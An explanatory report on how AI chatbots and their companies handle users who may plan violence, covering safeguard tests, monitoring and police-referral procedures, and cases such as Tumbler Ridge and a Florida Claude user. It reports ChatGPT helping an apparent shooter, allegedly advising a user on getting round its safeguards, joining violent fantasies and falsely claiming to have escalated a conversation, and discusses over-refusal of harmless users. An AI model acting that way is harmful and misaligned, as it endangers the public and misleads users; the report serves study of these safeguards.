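In April 2026 a reporter from Mother Jones tested ChatGPT by posing as somebody preparing for a mass shooting, without explicitly saying so. ChatGPT responded to the first attempt with refusals. In a second attempt shortly afterwards, it gave extensive and encouraging help for much of a conversation of about 20 minutes before becoming cautious again. One reporter's test cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the safeguards could fail badly. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the results and said it had already strengthened its safeguards.

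The reporter showed the whole conversation to a threat assessor with decades of experience, who agreed to comment anonymously. The practical help disturbed the assessor, who also noticed that almost nothing in the replies addressed any mixed feelings the user might have. The assessor said that young people who plan mass shootings are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves, and that a reply can appeal to the part of them that does not want to do it.

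The assessor suggested that ChatGPT ask what is wrong and show concern. At the right moment, it could urge the person to tell an adult about the thoughts, or say plainly that an attack is a bad idea and that help is available. ChatGPT did none of this and gave general reminders about safety and responsibility.

Suppose a 16-year-old writes that everyone at school deserves to suffer and then adds, "I don't even know if I mean it." A bare refusal would not address the teenager's uncertainty. A better reply would acknowledge that uncertainty, ask what happened that day and whether there is someone the teenager trusts, and give no information that would help with an attack.

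A chatbot can acknowledge a user's feelings without agreeing with the belief behind them. Dukić and colleagues recorded emotional validation (some acknowledgement of the user's feelings) in 43 per cent of ChatGPT's responses, although none of them encouraged extremism. Across all the chatbots, validation appeared more often in rebuttals than in uncritical agreement.

The assessor saw no evidence that chatbots can yet respond adequately to a potential attacker. Claude's results in the two larger tests suggest that some chatbots can at least discourage violence and direct people to help, but no test has measured whether such replies change what anyone does. The assessor's advice comes from case experience. A question that calms one person could strengthen another's fixation, as Fein and colleagues warned about interviews.

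### What scripted users leave out

Many of the active shooters the FBI studied spent a week or more planning, but a tester usually compresses that kind of planning into a few minutes. A real user might mention a lost job in March, a former manager in May and a gun in July, with hundreds of ordinary questions in between. A chatbot with access only to the July conversation has less information than one in a scripted test, where all the hints arrive together. A chatbot that can draw on earlier conversations might detect more than it could in a test with no conversation history.

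A long history with a user may also change how a model behaves. After months of confiding in a chatbot that usually agrees, a user may get a more indulgent reply than a stranger would. The ten-prompt conversations in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study are too short to test this well.

Testers also have to guess how dangerous people write. They can consult experts and published cases, but there are few such cases. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), the non-profit that tested more than 130 systems, counts just over 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. A company could run its current model on the chat logs from these cases and see where its replies or ratings change. The logs would still have the same selection bias as other attacker studies.

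### Harmless users who are refused

A chatbot that refused every question would never have helped an attacker in the campaign group's test. The scenarios all involved apparent attackers, so the results do not show how each chatbot treats a historian, a crime novelist or a woman who wants to know how her violent former husband might find her new address. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

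Suppose chatbot A refuses 95 per cent of people who are planning an attack and 10 per cent of harmless people who ask about violence, while chatbot B refuses 85 per cent and 1 per cent. If one asker in 10,000 is planning an attack, then among a million askers A refuses ten more attackers than B and about 90,000 more harmless people. A would look better on a test with only attackers, because the test would not count refusals of harmless people.

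That may be justified if the refusal withholds only a detail that hardly anyone needs, but much less so if the chatbot drops the subject altogether. The woman hiding from her former husband needs the information for her own safety. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may conclude that they should not mention them again.

Researchers could measure this by matching each dangerous user with several harmless ones who ask nearly the same thing, such as a student writing about a past attack or a parent worried about a son's messages. The test would score both the information the chatbot withheld from the dangerous user and the help it gave the others. It should include people who are angry but have no plan, since they are probably far more common than attackers, and Elevate's judges found them the hardest to agree about.

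## How monitoring systems now flag, review and refer

The company behind a chatbot has to decide whether a person should read a conversation and whether to tell anyone outside the company, whatever the chatbot replies. Since August 2025, OpenAI has described in several documents how it makes these decisions.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that assess users' text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses hash-matching, which converts a file into a short code and compares that code with those of known files. This works well for child abuse images that have circulated before. Threats of violence are usually newly worded, so OpenAI has to rely on classifiers and reasoning models, which can misinterpret them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that content the company should have blocked sometimes got through,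 usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. More sensitive classifiers would miss less of this content but would also give reviewers more to read.

Monitoring also depends on what the company chooses to look for. In early 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By August the company was describing a separate review route for users who seemed to be planning to harm others.

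Flags on that route went to a small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI says that reviewers consider whether the user has broken its rules and whether the user may carry out violence. Someone trying to win a bet who asks how to make a weapon has broken the rules but may not intend to hurt anyone. A man who asks what time his former wife's office closes may be planning to attack her without having broken any rule. Training in company policy prepares reviewers to spot rule-breaking, but it doesn't prepare them to spot users like him.

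A limited number of cases then go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk "using structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

If OpenAI finds a serious enough breach, it aims to ban the user immediately, though the user can appeal. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the person, but OpenAI can then no longer see what they are thinking about, and they may continue planning with another chatbot or without one.

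The last step is a referral to the police, for which OpenAI has published a threshold.

### How the threshold for a referral changed

In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a case involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026 it was saying that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The later wording is firmer about what the company will do and omits "serious physical". These differences may not mean much, because both posts are public summaries and reviewers presumably work from more detailed rules.

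More importantly, OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may not explicitly discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a man writes that he has lost his last custody appeal, that talking has got him nowhere and that he has taken his father's rifle out of storage. He has mentioned a weapon but no victim or date, so a reviewer could refer him under the flexible criteria but not under a rule that required all three details.

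Research on attackers supports the change, since fewer than half of the active shooters the FBI studied who had a specific target leaked anything about it. However, looser criteria also lead to more harmless people being referred. If they doubled the number of future attackers OpenAI referred but tripled its total referrals, the positive predictive value would fall by a third.

The threshold still requires the danger to be imminent, which could exclude someone in the early stages of planning. A police threat assessment unit could open a preliminary inquiry into such a person long before an attack was close.

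OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Some attackers also intend to die, so reviewers need to check whether a conversation about suicide mentions harming somebody else.

### Comparison with structured professional judgment

OpenAI's "structured criteria" sound like structured professional judgment, but its April 2026 account covers only some of the steps in that method:

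| Step | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Gather information from several sources | Reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. No mention of interviews or outside records |
| Rate a fixed list of factors | Structured criteria for the most serious cases, but no list |
| Explain how the factors could lead to violence | No mention |
| Imagine possible scenarios | No mention |
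| Decide the level of concern | An overall level of risk, but no definitions of the levels |
| Make a plan | Dismissal, further review, a ban or a referral |
| Review the case later | Attempts to detect new accounts, but no review date |

OpenAI may carry out some of these steps without describing them. It may also want to keep its criteria secret from users who would try to avoid a flag, although the factors in the HCR-20 and the TRAP-18 are public. Without publishing the criteria, the company could let outside assessors rate a sample of anonymised cases and then report how often they agreed with its staff.

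### The missing numbers

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Press reports had put the earlier figure at 15 to 30 a year. The increase could be due to the looser threshold, better detection, more users or more users planning violence, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people or how many led to arrests. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports about two cases, one in Brazil and one in Florida, but these don't show how the other referrals turned out.

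OpenAI is much more precise about child abuse material than about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but no figures for violence flags, referrals, outcomes or errors. This may be partly because American law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find. It is also easier to count illegal images than to establish whether someone would have attacked.

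To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the monitors flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many users OpenAI banned or referred. They would also need to know what the police found, and whether any attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred. If reviewers made 200 referrals, that would be one in ten of the flagged conversations they read if they read 2,000, but one in 10,000 if they read two million. In the second case, an outsider would want to know much more about the conversations reviewers dismissed.

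OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will explain how it detects and investigates violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures. The examples can show how reviewers reason, but because OpenAI will choose them, they will not show how often its reviewers are wrong.

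OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in mental distress have also been hard for outsiders to check. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that even members of the company's wellbeing council did not know how OpenAI had estimated the number of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### Reviewers' workload and delays

A correct flag is of little use if nobody reads it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

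An OpenAI job advert describes a team that handles the highest-priority safety, risk and regulatory escalations 24 hours a day. The company wants applicants with expertise in at least one of several fields, including content moderation, fraud prevention and privacy. Threat assessment is not one of the fields listed, although the company may employ threat assessors elsewhere.

A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose monitors raise 2,500 flags a day and each takes five minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 208 hours, which is a day's work for about 26 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the team can read only 2,000 flags a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 15,000 after a month. A new flag would then wait more than a week if reviewers read them in order.

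Reviewers can avoid delays in the most urgent cases by reading those first. But the software that ranks the flags then largely determines who waits, and it may rank angry messages above messages that show calm planning.

Users may also believe that somebody is reviewing a conversation when nobody is. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man it had drawn into delusions. When the man wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler describes these as false promises. The case did not involve violence, but a user who described a friend's plan to hurt someone might not call the police if ChatGPT claimed to have reported it already.

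### Responses short of a ban

In October 2026 OpenAI announced several measures that do not depend on a human reviewer and would begin rolling out within weeks. Under one of them, ChatGPT will give more guarded answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence. This resembles structured assessment in one respect, because the response depends on how the person has behaved, not only on the latest question.

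ChatGPT needs some record of earlier conversations to respond in this way. OpenAI has tested safety summaries, which give the model safety-related context from a user's other chats. With these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 per cent at responding safely when a user might harm others. That could mean a rise from 50 safe responses in 100 to 76, or from 10 to about 15.

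Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to a user in later conversations. If a summary recorded a novelist's murder plot as a real plan, for example, the novelist might get guarded answers to unrelated questions. By contrast, later records by the Prevent officers who dealt with the Southport attacker left out danger signs that colleagues had already noted.

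Some of ChatGPT's new limits apply even when a user shows no warning signs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will still discuss the effects on victims and how to recognise warning signs. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 from signals such as their behaviour, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age.

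ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence or seriously harming someone else. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Fixation is a sensible warning behaviour to look for, but once a chat ends, ChatGPT can no longer try to calm the user or suggest somebody to talk to.

Anthropic took a different approach when it let some Claude models end conversations in August 2025. It reserved the feature for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests and told the models not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Nobody has published a comparison of how the two policies affect what users do next.

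Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for paused accounts. Parents can do things an AI company cannot, such as checking whether a gun is missing. But companies need to test that these alerts arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in OpenAI's protections against suicide.

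### Rules and practice at other companies

Anthropic also combines automated monitoring with human enforcement. *Building Safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check conversations as they happen and can change how Claude responds or block an answer. For some kinds of misuse, software summarises individual conversations and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's support pages have also described applying stricter filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, then removing them after a period with few or no violations. Lifting the restriction when behaviour improves is closer to how threat assessors manage a case than a permanent ban is.

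These documents describe how Anthropic enforces its rules, which differs from assessing whether a user is dangerous. They mention no list of factors like those in the HCR-20 and no written formulation. The unconfirmed report about the woman who had used Claude like a diary suggests that a flag can lead to human review and then to the police.

Google's policy on government requests allows it to give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm, for example in a school shooting. The policy covers Google's services generally and does not explain how staff should assess a conversation with Gemini, its chatbot. Google has used human reviewers to check the quality of Gemini's answers, but according to its 2025 privacy guidance, it disconnected chats from users' accounts before reviewers saw them. This protects privacy, but a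 reviewer who came across a threat would not know who had written it.

Meta says it works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. It wrote that rule for its social networks, where other people can often see a threatening post and report it. Nobody else normally sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so Meta would have to rely more on its own monitoring.

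Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025. The ban protects teenagers without assessing them individually, but it does not help the company decide which adults to worry about.

A service built around fiction also has to work out when a user has stopped role-playing. In a study by doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls, described by the Pulitzer Center, xAI's Grok 4.1 often treated disturbing messages from a simulated user with delusions as role-play, and never checked whether the user was in a real crisis. The study did not test xAI's account monitoring or cover planned attacks, but a monitor that made the same assumption would dismiss a real threat as fiction before a human reviewer saw it.

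### Business accounts

Businesses often buy AI services on terms that limit who can read their data. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has let approved customers opt out of human review for abuse. OpenAI has offered some business customers zero data retention, under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. These terms help protect medical records, legal files and trade secrets.

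They also remove parts of the triage process. The model can still refuse a request, and an automated filter may still block it. But if the AI company's staff can't read the conversation, they can't judge a flag in context. If the company keeps no record, it can't connect a question about a manager's car in March with one about her home address in May.

The employer may be able to fill this gap. It may keep its own logs, and it has disciplinary records and can interview colleagues. An employer that buys a private AI service therefore needs to decide who will read serious flags, because the supplier may be unable to.

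### What school monitoring shows about false alarms

Schools have used automated monitoring for years, and public records laws let journalists examine the results. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans what American students write and store in their school accounts. The company's staff check what the software flags and alert the school if they think there is a problem.

In 2025 the Associated Press obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. In one case, Gaggle wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity.

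The alerts covered many problems besides violence, such as self-harm, bullying and drugs. These are all much more common than planned attacks, so a system that looked only for attackers would probably have a far lower success rate. The figures also don't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed, for example because the students wrote on their own phones.

The false alarms also show the limits of a second review that uses the same material as the first. Gaggle's staff may see an alarming paragraph without knowing that the teacher had asked for a horror story. A school can find out by asking the teacher. OpenAI's reviewers can look for clues elsewhere in a user's chats, but they have no one in the teacher's position to ask.

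A flag can have serious consequences for a student. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in grave danger, but the totals do not show how many needed hospital care or whether it helped them. In 2023 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found little evidence on the benefits or harms of using such software to prevent suicide.

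Gaggle covers only the beginning of a structured assessment. A school that uses Cornell's guidelines can carry out the remaining steps. If the school passes the alert straight to the police, it skips the interview that might have cleared the student.

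## Cases AI companies missed and cases they referred

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. In other cases AI companies did alert the police, who arrested users over attacks that had not happened.

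### The Tumbler Ridge record

The fullest account of OpenAI's part is a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack. Much of the other information comes from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and from a criminal case in the United States. *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (Bellisle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors charged a 30-year-old with conspiracy to commit murder. They allege that the accused encouraged the attacker and offered to livestream the shooting.

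| Date | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Police went to the future attacker's home after she started a fire while on drugs | Press report |
| Not published | Police took guns from the home and later returned them | Press report |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's monitors flagged her account. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without a referral | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Staff debated whether to tell the police, and company leaders decided against it | Press report. OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral |
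| Not published | She used a second ChatGPT account | OpenAI |
| August 2025 or earlier | She began exchanging messages with the person now charged | Allegation by prosecutors |
| 10 February 2026 | She carried out the attack | Police |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI began contacting Canadian police | Press report. Police confirm the contact |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI said that it would refer the banned account if it discovered it today | OpenAI |

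Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to a New York Times article on the website of Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm. The families allege that OpenAI "knew the Shooter was planning the attack". The company says it saw a breach of its rules but no credible and imminent planning. The June 2025 conversations would help settle this dispute, but neither OpenAI nor the police have released them.

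Official findings may take a long time. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026) reports that officials had called a coroner's inquest by May. In October, the RCMP (2026), Canada's national police force, said it had reviewed more than 90 interview statements, was still analysing material from online platforms and might pursue further charges. Neither the inquest nor any court appears to have published findings by early December.

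### What the reviewers decided

According to O'Leary, the reviewers decided in June 2025 that the user had broken OpenAI's rules but that the account did not warrant a referral. Mother Jones reports that long accounts of gun violence alarmed the safety team, but leaders overruled the idea of calling the police. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has said publicly only that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities.

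A later Mother Jones article, which did not disclose its sources, gives a more specific reason for the ban. According to the summary in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), the user had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous shopping mall. If this is accurate, naming a real place may have made her look less dangerous, because Tumbler Ridge is more than 400 miles from Vancouver and a reviewer could easily take a famous mall as the setting for a fantasy. But attackers often consider several targets, so an assessor would have asked which places this user could reach.

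A fixed list of factors would also have shown what the reviewers didn't know. They could probably have marked a preoccupation with mass killing as present, but they would have had to put "don't know" for access to guns, earlier violence, recent losses and alarm among people who knew her. They would next have written down how violence might come about. She might have been writing fiction, or been suicidal and drawn to earlier attackers, or been preparing an attack near home. These possibilities call for very different responses, and the local police already had some of the information that would have helped to tell them apart.

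This is a good argument for asking the police what they know, even about a user who does not seem about to attack. But OpenAI's reviewers have the same gaps in their knowledge of almost every user they read about, so if "don't know" were enough for a referral, the company would have to refer nearly everyone its monitors flag. It needs another way to pick out the few cases worth an enquiry. In June 2025, it could have used the disagreement among its staff. Several people whose job was to read such material thought this account might warrant a call to the police, and a structured procedure could have sent any case that divided reviewers to an experienced threat assessor.

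A leader in American threat assessment told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting a worry because they fear being wrong. But OpenAI's stated reasons deserve some weight. It told the Wall Street Journal that it also has to consider users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a young person and their family. A rule loose enough to catch every account like this one would make such visits common.

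### A changed rule and a closed case

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today describes the outcome under a different rule, so it is not quite an admission that the original decision was wrong. The company had brought in experts, including some from law enforcement, "several months" before her letter to help draw up the more flexible criteria. She wrote just over two weeks after the shooting, so this work must have begun before the shooting.

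Staff could therefore have gone back to accounts they had closed under the stricter rule. O'Leary does not mention any such review. OpenAI could have limited the review to accounts that staff had seriously considered referring. Threat assessors reopen a case when they get new information, and a new understanding of what counts as a warning is a similar reason to reopen one.

A review might still have missed this account. O'Leary credits the current rule to "continued learnings", and some of those may have come from the attack itself. Once a company knows which user became a killer, it can easily write criteria that fit her. A fairer test would have reviewers who do not know the outcome apply the new criteria to the June account and a few hundred others that OpenAI banned that month, and count how many they would refer.

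### What the ban changed

OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found the account only after the police publicly named the attacker, and then passed it to them.

Mother Jones alleges that ChatGPT used this account to advise her on how to get round its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation that the chatbot gave practical help with weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. OpenAI did not respond when The Canadian Press asked about the first of these articles. The RCMP would not say whether it had seen the conversations, but said that every company it had asked for data had complied.

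If the allegations are true, two safeguards failed. One should have connected the new account to a banned user. The other should have flagged the new conversations for their content, regardless of who wrote them. Better detection of returning users would fix only the first failure.

Even when a ban works, OpenAI can no longer see what the user is doing, and nobody else knows to pay attention. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on. In one recent case, a perpetrator evaded a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to the victims from at least ten email accounts. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker to limit its own risk and was content for her to use another chatbot.

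That motive is speculation. Leaving the account fully open would have been worse, since ChatGPT would have kept answering her. But OpenAI could have restricted what ChatGPT would discuss with her and kept reviewing the account for a few weeks. It could also have made a referral when it banned her, so that someone could monitor her after OpenAI no longer could. Losing information about most banned users does no harm, because they were never going to attack anyone. The loss matters most for the users whom staff have seriously considered referring, and there are few enough of them for the company to follow up.

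### Whether a referral could have prevented the attack

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that from the outside OpenAI seemed to have had the chance to prevent the deaths. That argument depends on what other people knew about the attacker. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, drug abuse and involuntary hospital treatment, and had left school several years earlier. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that news organisations went to court and in August 2026 obtained hundreds of pages of heavily redacted police documents. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns* reports that the documents describe an obsession with firearms.

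An officer who knew about the fire and the guns would have read the conversations very differently from a reviewer in another country who had only the text. The police would also have had eight months to act, far longer than in most emergencies.

Sceptics can use the same history to argue that a referral might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home, taken guns away and returned them. The warnings before Parkland and Southport reached the right agencies, which closed the cases. A referral in June 2025 could have led to one visit, a conversation and a closed file. The referral might also have arrived slowly, because OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police only after the attack.

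Another person may also have had a much clearer warning than OpenAI did. Prosecutors allege that the person now charged argued against the attack at various points while helping to prepare it, and never told the authorities. The head of the FBI's Seattle office said nobody knows whether the attacker would have gone ahead without this person's support. If she needed that support, her plans may not have been settled in June 2025. In that case, the police would have found less evidence of a plan, but she would also have been easier to dissuade.

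Whether an early police visit could have helped depends largely on when the guns arrived in her home. She took two from there, and the authorities say they were not the ones police had seized and returned. If they were already there in June 2025, officers might have had them removed. If they arrived later, an early visit would have helped only if it had led to continuing contact with the family. *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that police were still withholding information about the weapons in September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell when they arrived.

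People often confuse whether a referral would probably have prevented the attack with whether it was worth making. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 70 per cent chance that the police would follow up a referral, a 50 per cent chance that they would then find grounds to intervene, and a 40 per cent chance that the intervention would still be working eight months later. The chance of preventing the attack would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14 per cent. The referral would probably have failed, but a one in seven chance of saving eight people would still have justified an awkward police visit.

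The reviewers, however, did not know that the user would become a killer. If they had put the risk of an attack at 1 per cent, a referral would have had about a one in 700 chance of preventing one (0.01 × 0.14). It is much less clear whether that chance justifies sending police to a teenager's home, and anyone judging the June decision has to answer that question without using what happened in February.

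OpenAI's chief executive apologized to the town in April. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In it, the chief executive accepted that the company should have alerted the police, but that doesn't settle what the police would have done with the information.

### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The television station WCTV obtained the accused man's ChatGPT logs from a state attorney's office, so they are better sourced than those from Tumbler Ridge. Over several months, he had told ChatGPT that he was lonely and suicidal and that women hated him. He had also asked what happens in court to people who commit school shootings and when the student union was busiest.

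Few reviewers would have worried about any one of these remarks. Many people are lonely, law students ask about sentencing, and anyone meeting a friend for lunch might want to avoid a crowd. The combination is much rarer. Suppose that future attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to discuss suicide, 50 times as likely to ask about the prosecution of school shooters, and four times as likely to ask when a building is busy. If the three signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 4,000. A probability of one in 100,000 would rise to about one in 26. The question about the student union alone would raise it to only about one in 25,000.

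Real signs overlap, so this exaggerates the increase. Someone writing a thesis on campus shootings might ask both factual questions. Journalists also picked these remarks out of a long log after the attack, and nobody has published how many other users asked the same things. The example still shows why a monitor that reads messages one at a time would miss such a user.

The accused also asked ChatGPT a practical question about a gun less than three minutes before the shooting began, and it answered. No human reviewer could have read a flag, located the user and alerted the police in that time. By then only the model's reply could have made a difference. An earlier pattern of warning signs would have been a reason to refuse even a question that gun owners commonly ask.

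OpenAI identified the suspect's account after it learned of the shooting and gave the information to the police in late April 2025. Its staff were weighing the Tumbler Ridge account only about two months after the company learned that a suspected mass shooter had confided in ChatGPT. Mother Jones reports that Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing.

### The Texas pupil

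The Wall Street Journal has described another user whom OpenAI did not report. A teenager in Texas spent hours asking ChatGPT to write scenarios in which he attacked his own school, and ChatGPT joined in. He sometimes asked for tactical information. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since.

The outcome is weak evidence that they were right. Even if one in ten such pupils went on to attack someone, a company that ignored them all would appear right in nine cases out of ten and face an inquiry into the tenth. OpenAI would also be unlikely to hear about a fight, an assault or a suicide attempt that did not make the news.

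Based on the published descriptions, his conversations may have been more alarming than those that led OpenAI to ban an account in June 2025. He wrote about a place he could reach and people he saw every day, while she is said to have asked about a distant mall. If reviewers had been forced to refer only one of them based on the text alone, they could reasonably have chosen him.

His case also suits the kind of assessment schools already carry out. A team could have interviewed him, asked his parents about guns and found out whether he was being bullied, without an arrest. To arrange this, OpenAI would have had to work out which school he attended and find somebody there trained to respond. A report to the police was a cruder measure, and the company may have hesitated partly for that reason.

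### Two messages to Claude

The Florida case involving Claude began with plain statements, according to the arrest report described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was a last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

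Anthropic's monitors reportedly flagged the messages, and human reviewers passed them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home before the end of the month. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) presents the referral as fact, although Anthropic had not confirmed it to Tech Times UK.

If the arrest report is accurate, the messages contained a target, a time and a weapon, so even a strict rule would have supported a referral. Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose a user's information in an emergency if this may avert imminent physical harm or death. However, she had said that she would act immediately and evidently had not done so in the 20 hours between the messages, which suggests that she was venting. But a newly bought gun would have made her more capable of an attack than she had been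 the day before. Unlike the reviewers, the police could check whether the gun existed.

The woman told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. By her account, she had sent nothing to the sheriff's office, which learned of the messages only because a company passed them on. This makes little difference to a threat assessor, because a diary can also reveal intent. It matters much more to a criminal court, which may have to decide whether words typed to a chatbot are a threat to the people they describe. No verdict has been reported.

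The agency that arrested her was also the one she had allegedly threatened. Deputies who think somebody plans to shoot them have good reason to act quickly, but they will find it hard to judge calmly whether the threat is serious. Once she was in custody, an assessor from another agency could have interviewed her and examined why she wrote the messages. Prosecution does not address whatever made her feel that this was a last chance.

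Such referrals may be becoming more common. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report that at least three such conversations have reached the police since August.

### Fifty-four days in Brazil

A Brazilian case shows how much a referral can harm a user before anyone has established what he intended. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, describes a 36-year-old farmer who wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months. Police say he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. They also believe he discussed attacks on schools, churches and police officers.

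OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June 2026. They had treated the case as urgent because early information suggested he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

At his home they found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. A police chief said that everything the platform had reported proved to be true, but the published evidence does not establish that. The noose supports the idea that he was suicidal, but we can infer little from it about his son. The importance of the bottles was still unclear in September, when investigators were waiting for laboratory results.

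The farmer denies he meant to harm the boy. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. Some of the messages do read like those of a man trying to understand himself. In one, he wrote that he wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from. In another, he said he had offered somebody money to kill both him and his son, and that the person had refused because a child was involved.

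The second message is especially useful to an assessor because it describes an event that investigators could check. If they find the person who refused, they will have evidence from outside the chat. If no such person exists, the lawyer's account becomes more plausible, though the man could have invented one story and meant another. Police were still examining his phone, which may help settle this.

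He spent 54 days in custody. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) reports that he was freed because the investigation had taken too long, so his release does not mean he was cleared. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him. He must wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother.

These conditions protect the child and harm the farmer much less than prison would. Since he reportedly had almost no contact with his son beyond paying maintenance, a ban on contact takes little from him if he is innocent. Detaining him for a few days while police searched the house and spoke to the mother would be easy to defend. The remaining weeks are harder to justify if the investigation caused the delay and he did not.

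OpenAI has cited a case in Brazil, apparently this one, as a referral that helped disrupt a violent plot. That may turn out to be right, but BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that the case raises the question of what should happen when a chatbot detects a possible threat before any crime is committed.

### The cases nobody publishes

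The public hears about these decisions through attacks, arrests and leaks, which produce a very uneven sample:

| What happened | How it usually becomes public | Known example |
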